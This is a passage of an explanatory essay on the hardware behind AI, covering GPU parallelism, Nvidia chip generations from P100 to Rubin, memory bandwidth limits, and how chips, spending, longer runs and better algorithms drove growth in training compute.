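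Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned a newer brain-based forecast, replied that such estimates can still serve as rough bounds, because once computing far beyond the brain's is cheap, it becomes harder to believe that AI will remain out of reach for long. The writer Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute in 2022, gave the method some weight because natural and artificial devices for the same task often differ in efficiency by only a few orders of magnitude. But at a doubling time of 24 months, a difference of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by 20 years. Yudkowsky's objection therefore rules out forecasting a particular year, even with perfect knowledge of future hardware, but still allows forecasting a wide range of dates.

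## Why neural networks could use parallel chips

After 2004, extra transistors mostly helped programs that could do many things at once. Few ordinary programs could, but neural networks could because most of their computation is matrix multiplication.

An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the products, and training adjusts the weights. A layer's weights form a table of numbers, or matrix. When the network processes a batch of examples together, their values form a second matrix, and the layer's main computation is multiplying the two.

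Each entry in the product of two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n* multiplications and about *n* additions, and there are *n*² entries. Counting both inputs and the result, the product takes

2*n*³ operations on 3*n*² numbers

or 2*n* ÷ 3 operations per number. For *n* = 1,000, that is 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, or 667 for each. No entry depends on another, so a chip can calculate thousands of them at the same time. Each input number also contributes to 1,000 results, so a chip that keeps it close by can use it many times for each trip to memory.

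Training is partly sequential, because each update to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. But a single update of a large network contains billions of independent operations, so under Amdahl's law the sequential part does little to limit the speedup from parallel chips.

### CPUs and GPUs

A CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, has to run any program quickly, including programs that branch unpredictably. Its designers use most of the transistors for caches and for circuits that predict branches and reorder instructions. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally had the narrower job of computing pixel colours. It ran the same short program for every pixel, and the pixels could be processed in any order, so designers could fill much of the chip with simple arithmetic units.

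Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, described one such chip, in Nvidia's GTX 280 graphics card. It had 240 small cores in 30 groups of eight, and each group shared 16 kilobytes of very fast memory. That memory could hold two 45 × 45 blocks of 32-bit numbers, so a group could fetch the blocks once and use each number 45 times.

A CPU relies on its caches to avoid waiting for main memory. A GPU instead keeps thousands of threads (separate sequences of instructions) ready, and when one has to wait for data, the cores work on another. This works best when neighbouring cores carry out the same instruction and read neighbouring memory locations, which the chip can fetch together. Matrix multiplication meets both conditions, while most office software meets neither.

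### The experiments of 2009 to 2012

Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data. Spreading the examples across CPU cores worked badly because each weight update depended on earlier ones, so they looked for parallel work within each update. The table shows how long the GTX 280 and a 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU took to process a million image patches.

| Weights in the model | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
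|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 seconds | 39 seconds | 13 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 seconds | 184 seconds | 16 |
| 37 million | 93,586 seconds | 1,376 seconds | 68 |
| 45 million | 125,381 seconds | 1,726 seconds | 73 |

The GPU's speed-up evidently grew because the CPU program became much less efficient on larger models. The researchers instead credited the GPU's more efficient handling of large matrices, but from the second row of their timings to the last, the model grew 11-fold, the GPU's time 9-fold and the CPU's time 42-fold. The usual peak figures are about 930 billion FLOP/s for the GPU and about 50 billion for the CPU, a ratio of 18. The 16-fold speed-up is therefore a fairer measure of the hardware than the 73-fold one.

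Training time for a network with about 100 million weights still fell from several weeks to around a day. The comparable networks that Raina and colleagues found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

Their main difficulty was moving data onto the card. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and they attributed only 0.5 percent of that to the calculation. That share is too low, since doing 2 billion operations in 0.1 milliseconds would require about 20 times the card's peak rate. At the peak rate, the calculation would take about 2 milliseconds, a tenth of the total, but transfers probably still took most of the time. To limit transfers, the researchers kept the weights permanently in the card's memory and sent training examples in large batches.

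Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same card to test whether large, plain networks trained by backpropagation did not work or just needed more computing power. Until 2007, programmers could only use a GPU by writing their calculations as drawing operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. Using CUDA, Cireşan and colleagues ran the main training calculations 40 times as fast as on a 2.66 GHz quad-core CPU.

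The best network Cireşan and colleagues trained had 12 million weights, took 114.5 hours to train and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits. At a fortieth of the speed, training would have taken more than six months. The previous record was 39 errors, and a difference of four could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that the old method worked than that it beat its rivals. They suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than in algorithms, although they had also helped the network by distorting the training images differently on every pass.

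In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network with 60 million weights that learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. Their entry in that year's ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of several such networks. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

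Krizhevsky and colleagues did not time a CPU for comparison, so their result shows what GPUs made practical but does not measure how much faster they were. They also used a simpler function inside each neuron, which in one test let a small network learn six times as fast. Each card's 3 gigabytes of memory limited the size of the network, so they split the neurons evenly between two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. They expected faster GPUs and larger datasets to improve the results without further changes.

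All three experiments measured speed-ups on hardware that has long been obsolete. Nvidia had designed these cards for video games, not neural networks, and the video game market had already paid for much of their development.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses "hardware lottery" to describe a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. In her account, neural networks struggled for decades because CPUs handle large matrix products poorly, and succeeded once researchers repurposed gaming chips (GPUs). She compares a 2012 project that used 16,000 CPU cores with a later one that did the same task on four GPUs. She gives the capsule network, an alternative design for recognising images, as an example of an idea that loses, because some of its operations run inefficiently on chips built for matrix multiplication.

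The GPU experiments support the claim that hardware delayed neural networks. They cannot show that a better idea lost out to neural networks, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed on different chips. The word "lottery" also overstates the role of luck. Moving data takes time and energy on any chip, so a method that uses each number many times has an advantage that does not depend on demand for video games.

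Researchers can also influence hardware, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out. After neural networks succeeded on GPUs, for instance, Nvidia added circuits designed for them. On the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind considered the view that neural networks succeeded on merit, because they improve with more computation. But they still worried about a feedback loop in which chips favour certain methods, those methods dominate research, and manufacturers then specialise the chips further. For example, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers, the network design behind most language models, could discourage work on generating text by diffusion, which starts from noise and refines it.

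### Throughput and transistor counts

The next table covers Nvidia's data-centre chips over ten years. The rates are dense, meaning they count every multiplication. Nvidia often advertises a rate twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. The figures for the older chips are Nvidia's usual specifications, and those for Blackwell are for the version in GB200 systems.

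| Chip | Transistors | 16-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Lowest-precision floating-point rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | 15.3 billion | 21 | 21 (16-bit) | 300 |
| V100, 2017 | 21.1 billion | 125 | 125 (16-bit) | 300 |
| A100, 2020 | 54.2 billion | 312 | 312 (16-bit) | 400 |
| H100, 2022 | 80 billion | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 700 |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 208 billion on two pieces | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 1,200 |
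| Rubin, 2026 | 336 billion on two pieces | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | about 2,400 |

The rates for Rubin come from Nvidia's specifications. Its power figure is an estimate, double Blackwell's, because a rack of 72 Rubin chips uses about twice as much power as the Blackwell rack, according to Shrivastava's *What is Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI computing system*.

Between 2016 and 2026, the transistor count grew 22-fold, somewhat less than the 32-fold that Moore's law predicts. The rate of 16-bit arithmetic grew 189-fold. The gain is about 1,650-fold if 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 is compared with 4-bit arithmetic in 2026.

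| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More transistors on each piece of silicon | 11 |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 |
| More 16-bit operations per transistor, mainly from matrix units | 8.6 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones | 8.75 |

Matrix units are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation. Those in the V100 multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications. One instruction starts all 64, and each input number is used four times, so more of the chip's area and energy goes into arithmetic. Comparing the P100 with the V100 nearly isolates the effect of matrix units. Power stayed at 300 watts and ordinary 32-bit throughput rose 1.5-fold, while 16-bit throughput rose 5.9-fold. Matrix units therefore contributed a factor of about 4 in one year.

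Lower precision helps because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. Neural networks tolerate coarse numbers because each result adds up many products, and small rounding errors partly cancel. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor that fits those values to the range the group needs.

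The table has no separate row for higher power because power overlaps with the other rows. More transistors, or a second piece of silicon, help only if the chip has enough power to run them. From the P100 to Rubin, power rose about 8-fold and 16-bit operations per joule rose about 24-fold, which multiply to give the 189-fold gain. The dark silicon forecast had assumed that power would stay fixed. Removing the extra heat requires better cooling, and Shrivastava reports that Rubin's rack is Nvidia's first to use liquid cooling throughout.

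Programs that can't use the matrix units gained much less. Ordinary 32-bit throughput rose 12-fold, from 10.6 to 130 trillion FLOP/s, which is less than the growth in transistors. Such a program ran at half the P100's best rate, but on Rubin it runs at about one thirtieth of the 16-bit rate and less than one 250th of the 4-bit rate, so the penalty Hooker described for unusual ideas has grown.

For the same reason, a forecast can be right about GPUs and still miss most of the gain for AI. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the progress, while clock speeds had barely risen. It predicted that 32-bit performance would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Rubin is already in that range at 1.3 × 10^14, but the model excluded matrix units, which bring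 Rubin to 4 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers.

### Misleading comparisons

Nvidia's headline comparisons often reflect more than one change. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell at inference, which means running a finished model. This comparison uses Rubin's speed of 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion FLOP/s), which relies on hardware that compresses data during the calculation. Without that compression, the gain with 4-bit numbers is 3.5-fold. With 16-bit numbers, the gain is only 1.6-fold, the same as the growth in transistors.

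Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, but that total covers two pieces of silicon with 168 billion each. Nvidia's transistor counts doubled every 2.2 years after 2016 when counted per package, but every 2.9 years when counted per piece of silicon.

Some transistor counts include memory. SiliconANGLE repeats Nvidia's figure of 220 trillion transistors for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, but the chips themselves account for only 24 trillion. Most of the rest must be in the memory, since Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* puts the memory attached to each Rubin at another 2.5 trillion transistors. The 40-million-fold gain in that headline cannot describe a single chip. Rubin's 50 petaflops is only about 2,400 times the P100's 16-bit rate, so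 a further factor of 17,000 has to come from larger systems or a different measure.

Dense and sparse rates cause similar confusion. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second. That is the sparse 8-bit rate, which is twice the dense rate, so it also doubles the chip's apparent energy efficiency.

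### Gains that can happen only once

Going from 16 bits to 4 halved the length of each number twice. Only two more halvings are possible before each number has a single bit, and the loss of accuracy grows with each one. Rubin's low-precision gain also partly reflects how Nvidia chose to use the silicon, because the chip's 8-bit rate is 4.4 times its 16-bit rate. Nvidia cannot keep shifting the chip towards shorter numbers once most of the arithmetic already uses them.

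The gain from matrix units is likewise mostly one-time. Designers can enlarge or improve the units, but they can move a network's matrix products out of ordinary arithmetic circuits only once. After that, the remaining operations take up a growing share of the time. *Defying Moore*, an article on chip economics in Communications of the ACM, reports timings for ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. Batch normalisation, a simple rescaling step, took 40 percent of the training time on the V100 and 50 percent on the faster A100, while the share of the main matrix-like operations fell from 41 to 31 percent.

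A manufacturer can add more pieces of silicon to a package or raise the power again, but neither makes the silicon itself more productive. A package with four pieces needs roughly twice the silicon of one with two, and raising the power requires more electricity and more cooling. Higher density is the only source of gains in the table that chip makers have drawn on repeatedly for decades, and its growth has slowed since 2020.

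### Getting data to the arithmetic

Chips' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the rate at which memory can supply numbers. The P100's memory delivered 0.73 trillion bytes per second and Rubin's delivers 19.2 trillion, a 26-fold increase. Because Rubin's 4-bit numbers take up a quarter of the space of the P100's 16-bit numbers, its memory can deliver about 105 times as many numbers per second, but the chip can perform 1,650 times as many operations per second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the P100 had to use each number it fetched for about 58 operations, while Rubin has to use each one for about 910.

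Large matrices allow that much reuse, but the batch has to be large as well. If a layer has *n* × *n* weights and the network processes *b* examples together, the work is 2*n*²*b* operations. When *b* is much smaller than *n*, most of the numbers fetched are weights, so

operations per weight fetched = 2*b*

By this rule, the P100 needed a batch of about 29 examples to keep its arithmetic units busy, and Rubin needs about 455 at 4-bit precision. Training batches are usually large enough, because developers can process thousands of examples or words together.

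Running a large language model is harder because it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the previous ones, and producing one for a single user requires reading all the weights. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes. Rubin needs 7.3 milliseconds to read them but only 0.035 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Using 4-bit weights cuts the reading time to 1.8 milliseconds, which can matter more than the faster arithmetic.

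Companies reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. However, the model stores intermediate results for every conversation and has to read those separately. Serving more users at once can also make each one wait longer for an answer.

Memory also limits how much AI programs gain from smaller transistors. *Defying Moore* divides a program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by other delays. For language models it uses shares of 64, 26 and 10 percent. Shrinking a chip's design from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast and reduces the other delays by a factor of about 2.6, but leaves the memory as it was:

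speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

Three generations of doubling would suggest an eightfold gain. The calculation covers only the effect of smaller transistors, although new chips usually have faster memory too. Even with faster memory, programs gain less than the peak rates imply. From the V100 to the A100, the peak 16-bit rate rose 2.5-fold, but the article's six test programs ran only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast.

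Memory capacity is a further constraint, because the largest models don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, which would fill 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or seven Rubins with 288. The chips then have to exchange data, as the two cards did in 2012. Nvidia lists Rubin's link to other GPUs at 3 trillion bytes per second, less than a sixth of the speed of its own memory. Katti and colleagues write that language models grow 240-fold every two years while memory only doubles. That growth rate cannot have lasted, because starting from GPT-3's 175 billion weights in 2020, it would have produced models with 10 quadrillion by 2024.

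The industry's main response has been high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack DRAM chips, connect them with vertical wires and place the stack beside the processor. Over this short distance, thousands of fine wires can carry data at once, using less energy per bit than the longer connections on a circuit board. HBM is why memory bandwidth grew slightly faster than transistor counts from the P100 to Rubin. Getting the latest version to its planned speed has been difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 trillion bytes per second, but Nvidia's specifications later listed 19.2 trillion.

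HBM depends on advanced packaging, which joins separate pieces of silicon so closely that they can work almost like one chip. According to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*, Rubin uses a TSMC packaging method to connect two processors, each as large as a lithography machine can print. Each memory stack also needs space beside the processors, so adding more stacks requires a larger and more expensive package.

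Another option is to keep the weights on the processor. Groq's chips do this with SRAM, which is much faster than HBM, and Tom's Hardware lists the Groq 3 alongside Rubin in Nvidia's new systems. But SRAM cells have hardly shrunk in recent process nodes, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Katti and colleagues favour neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain and can calculate inside the memory. They think these chips suit sensors and robots first, and are unlikely to work alongside Nvidia's GPUs in data-centre racks soon.

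## What drove the growth of AI computing

Nvidia's best chip became 189 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic between 2016 and 2026. Training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over ten years, so faster chips explain only part of that growth. Developers also bought many more chips and ran them for longer.

### The factors in a training run

The compute that goes into training a model is the product of four numbers:

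training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × length of the run in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice, and analysts usually assume a third to 40 percent. In terms of money, the same total is

training compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar

Counting chips and counting money can lead to different explanations of the growth. If a developer switches to chips that are twice as fast and cost twice as much, the extra computing comes from better hardware when counted in chips and from a bigger budget when counted in money. Longer runs also cost money, even if the developer buys nothing new, because they use up more of each chip's life. A three-month run uses a sixteenth of the life of a chip that lasts four years, and a six-month run uses an eighth.

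Developers often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of a blog post from May 2018, used two methods. One was to count the operations. AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet competition, went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and each image took 0.75 billion pairs of a multiplication and an addition:

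1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 = 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The 2 counts both operations in each pair, and the 3 allows for the backward pass that adjusts the weights. The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet ran for about 5.5 days (475,200 seconds) on two graphics cards with a peak rate of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s:

2 × 1.58 trillion × 475,200 × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The methods agree less well for other systems, and OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

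### OpenAI's 3.4 months

OpenAI's post *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a 7-fold increase over the same period.

OpenAI attributed the growth partly to chips designed for AI, but mostly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. One of its examples, a project that automatically tested 12,800 network designs, used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, mostly because it used 400 times as many chips. It also ran 5.1 times as long, on chips that were 2.7 times as fast.

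If AI compute grows tenfold a year, it soon becomes unaffordable. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called this growth astoundingly fast and examined what would happen if it continued. According to OpenAI, the largest training runs of the time used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow 7.7-fold a year to keep up. At that rate, a $5 million project would have reached $1 trillion in six years, by 2024.

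OpenAI later added results from 1959 to 2012, when training compute doubled about every two years, much like transistor counts. The booms and slumps in AI funding are barely visible in that trend.

### What a larger dataset changed

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis, and fits separate trends to three groups of systems.

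| Group | Systems | Doubling time | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
| Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| Unusually large systems, 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17 months |

When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the two datasets hardly conflict. Either growth slowed after 2017, or a few companies began building exceptionally large systems around 2015 and OpenAI mixed these with ordinary ones. They preferred the second explanation, which treats the large systems as a separate trend. But they picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and said they were not confident in the division.

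The 3.4-month doubling trend in training compute did not last. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the record more than 500-fold. CSET's *AI and Compute* nevertheless described the trend as continuing more or less without interruption, which fits the average since 2012 better than the final years of that period.

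AlphaGo Zero was also unusually expensive. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. One company's decision to spend heavily on a game-playing program in 2017 therefore shifts the measured trend for years before and after.

### Five times a year

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with about three times as many compute estimates. Training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Excluding AlphaGo Zero and a related program, growth among the ten largest models at any time was faster at first and slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, possibly because early experiments used little of the hardware already available and researchers could scale up quickly by using more. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters.

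To test its growth rates, Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 and projected forward to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The last two rows show the same test for the 3.4-month trend and Moore's law.

| Assumed growth | Projection for March 2023 | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 1 × 10^25 | Half |
| 5 times a year | 3 × 10^25 | 1.5 times |
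| Doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10^26 | 15 times |
| Doubling every two years | 8 × 10^23 | One twenty-fifth |

The test is less impressive than it looks for the top two rows, because Epoch AI derived the rates from data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found growth of anywhere from 3 to 7 times a year.

Epoch AI now estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 4 to 6. The estimates have become harder to check as companies have published less about their models.

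Epoch AI also measured how fast each factor had grown since 2018 in the largest training runs.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 41 percent |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 33 percent |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41 times | 27 percent |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. A factor that grows 1.41-fold a year contributes log 1.41 to the total, which is the sum of all three logarithms. Utilisation also seems to have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models. Almost three quarters of the growth came from using more chips and longer runs, neither of which requires better chips.

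### Larger supercomputers

The machines that train the models show a similar split. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked in the top ten when they started operating. Performance on 16-bit numbers grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. This growth came equally from more chips and better ones, each contributing 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year and power demand 2.0-fold.

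The leading machine changed as follows.

| | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | xAI | |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 times |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 57 times |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | about $200 million | about $7 billion | 35 times |
| Power | 13 megawatts | about 300 megawatts | 23 times |

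Pilz and colleagues give Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s in a footnote, but 27,648 chips at 125 trillion FLOP/s each come to a tenth of that, about 3.5 × 10^18. The lower figure also agrees with their statement that Colossus is over 50 times as fast as Summit.

On these figures, performance per dollar rose only 1.6-fold in six years. But across all the leading machines, performance grew 2.5-fold a year and cost 1.9-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance every year, or about 5 times as much after six years. Summit is a poor starting point because it was unusually large for its time and public laboratories often get discounts. The cost figures are also rough. Pilz and colleagues expect 90 percent of their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost, and their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

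Companies' machines grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.9-fold. The companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Measured at the fastest number format each chip supports, the leading company machines grew about 3.0-fold a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year, and

3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2

which is the rate at which training compute grew over nearly the same period. The growth of training compute thus needs no explanation beyond larger machines and longer runs. To illustrate the change in scale, Epoch AI calculated that Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours.

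According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include the cost of running models and experiments as well as training.

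### What a dollar buys

A newer estimate by Epoch AI found that performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, adjusted for inflation, with a 90 percent range of 1.36 to 1.66. This is faster than the 1.3-fold a year implied by the supercomputer data. Epoch AI calculated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter. It multiplied each chip's peak rate by the length in bits of the numbers the chip operates on, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement.

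Performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it roughly doubled in a year. Because the series has only 12 quarters and includes this jump, a fitted trend depends heavily on when the series ends. From the first of those quarters to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in 2.75 years, or 1.4-fold a year.

The average also depends on who makes the chips. Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, while Nvidia's GB300, a version of Blackwell, delivered 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI used Nvidia's selling price, which includes a high profit margin, and Google's cost of having the TPU made. An outside buyer would probably have paid more for the TPU.

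A longer comparison shows how little of the improvement came from cheaper transistors. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors and the P100 has 15.3 billion, a 13.6-fold increase, so transistors per dollar rose by

13.6 ÷ 5.5 = 2.5

in nine years, or by about 11 percent a year. The remaining factor of 15 came from getting more computation out of each transistor, mainly through matrix units. The prices include memory and Nvidia's margin, so they say little about TSMC's manufacturing costs. They do show what happened to the ratio that matters to a buyer, and it doubled only about every seven years.

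### The share that came from cheaper chips

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much, the rest of the growth is 5 ÷ 1.3 = 3.8-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware supplies

log 1.3 ÷ log 5 = 0.16

or 16 percent of the growth. The table repeats the calculation with the newer price-performance figure and with both ends of Epoch AI's ranges.

| Growth of training compute | Growth of performance per dollar | Growth left to explain | Share from cheaper hardware |
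|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 1.3 times | 3.8 times | 16 percent |
| 5 times a year | 1.49 times | 3.4 times | 25 percent |
| 6 times a year | 1.36 times | 4.4 times | 17 percent |
| 4 times a year | 1.66 times | 2.4 times | 37 percent |

Cost data provide a check. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3.4 in the second row. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, compute per dollar rose 1.75-fold a year and accounted for 39 percent of compute growth on a log scale. The 1.75 figure reflects more than the price-performance of chips, because the paper's costs include energy and staff, and developers also get more compute per dollar when they raise utilisation or switch to number formats with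 fewer bits.

Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for between a sixth and two fifths of the growth in AI computing, and higher spending accounts for most of it in every version of the calculation. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reaches the same conclusion for the whole period since 2010.

### A billionfold in thirteen years

Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet in 2012. A billion is 30 doublings, so training compute doubled every 5.2 months. Doubling every two years would have increased it by a factor of about 90.

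The hardware gives a rough check on the estimate for Grok 4. At 40 percent utilisation, xAI's Colossus performs 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and would need 72 days to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a plausible length for a training run. Assuming Grok 4 was trained this way, the billionfold increase breaks down as follows.

| Factor | AlexNet | Grok 4 on all of Colossus | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
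| Chips | 2 | 200,000 | 100,000 times |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.58 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 630 times |
| Length of the run | 5.5 days | 72 days | 13 times |
| Utilisation | 33 percent | 40 percent | 1.2 times |

AlexNet's graphics cards had about 3 billion transistors each, and the H100s in Colossus have 80 billion. The increase in transistors accounts for a factor of 27 in the 630-fold gain in speed per chip. The remaining factor of about 24 came from getting more computation out of each transistor, partly by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The number of chips grew by a far larger factor than these two combined. That growth required networks that connect many thousands of chips, programs that divide the work among them, and someone willing to pay for it.

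### Algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. In an early study, Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate for programs that predict text. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a formula in which a model's error depends on its number of weights *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

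error = *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. To represent better methods, the researchers assumed that each weight and each word of data counts for more every year, and estimated the rate of increase from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two improvements multiply. For example, if methods doubled the value of a weight every 12 months and of a word every 24 months, the value of compute would double every 8 months. The researchers' estimate was close to this, at 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of about 5 to 14.

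Better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given ability about 2.7-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this to 3 and concludes that inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to watch a growing amount of hardware, because less and less of it would be enough to train such a model. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that increases in compute had improved language models more than better methods had.

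In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that earlier data implied for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but all the changes together, including a switch from an older network design called the LSTM, gave only 7.9. Even with inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

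Much of the missing gain appears only in large models. Transformers, which replaced LSTMs after 2017, needed 7.9 times less compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times less at a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data contributed another factor of 3.7. In all, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain to be explained. The extrapolation also covers a wide range, since the largest transformer they trained for it had 29 million weights and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

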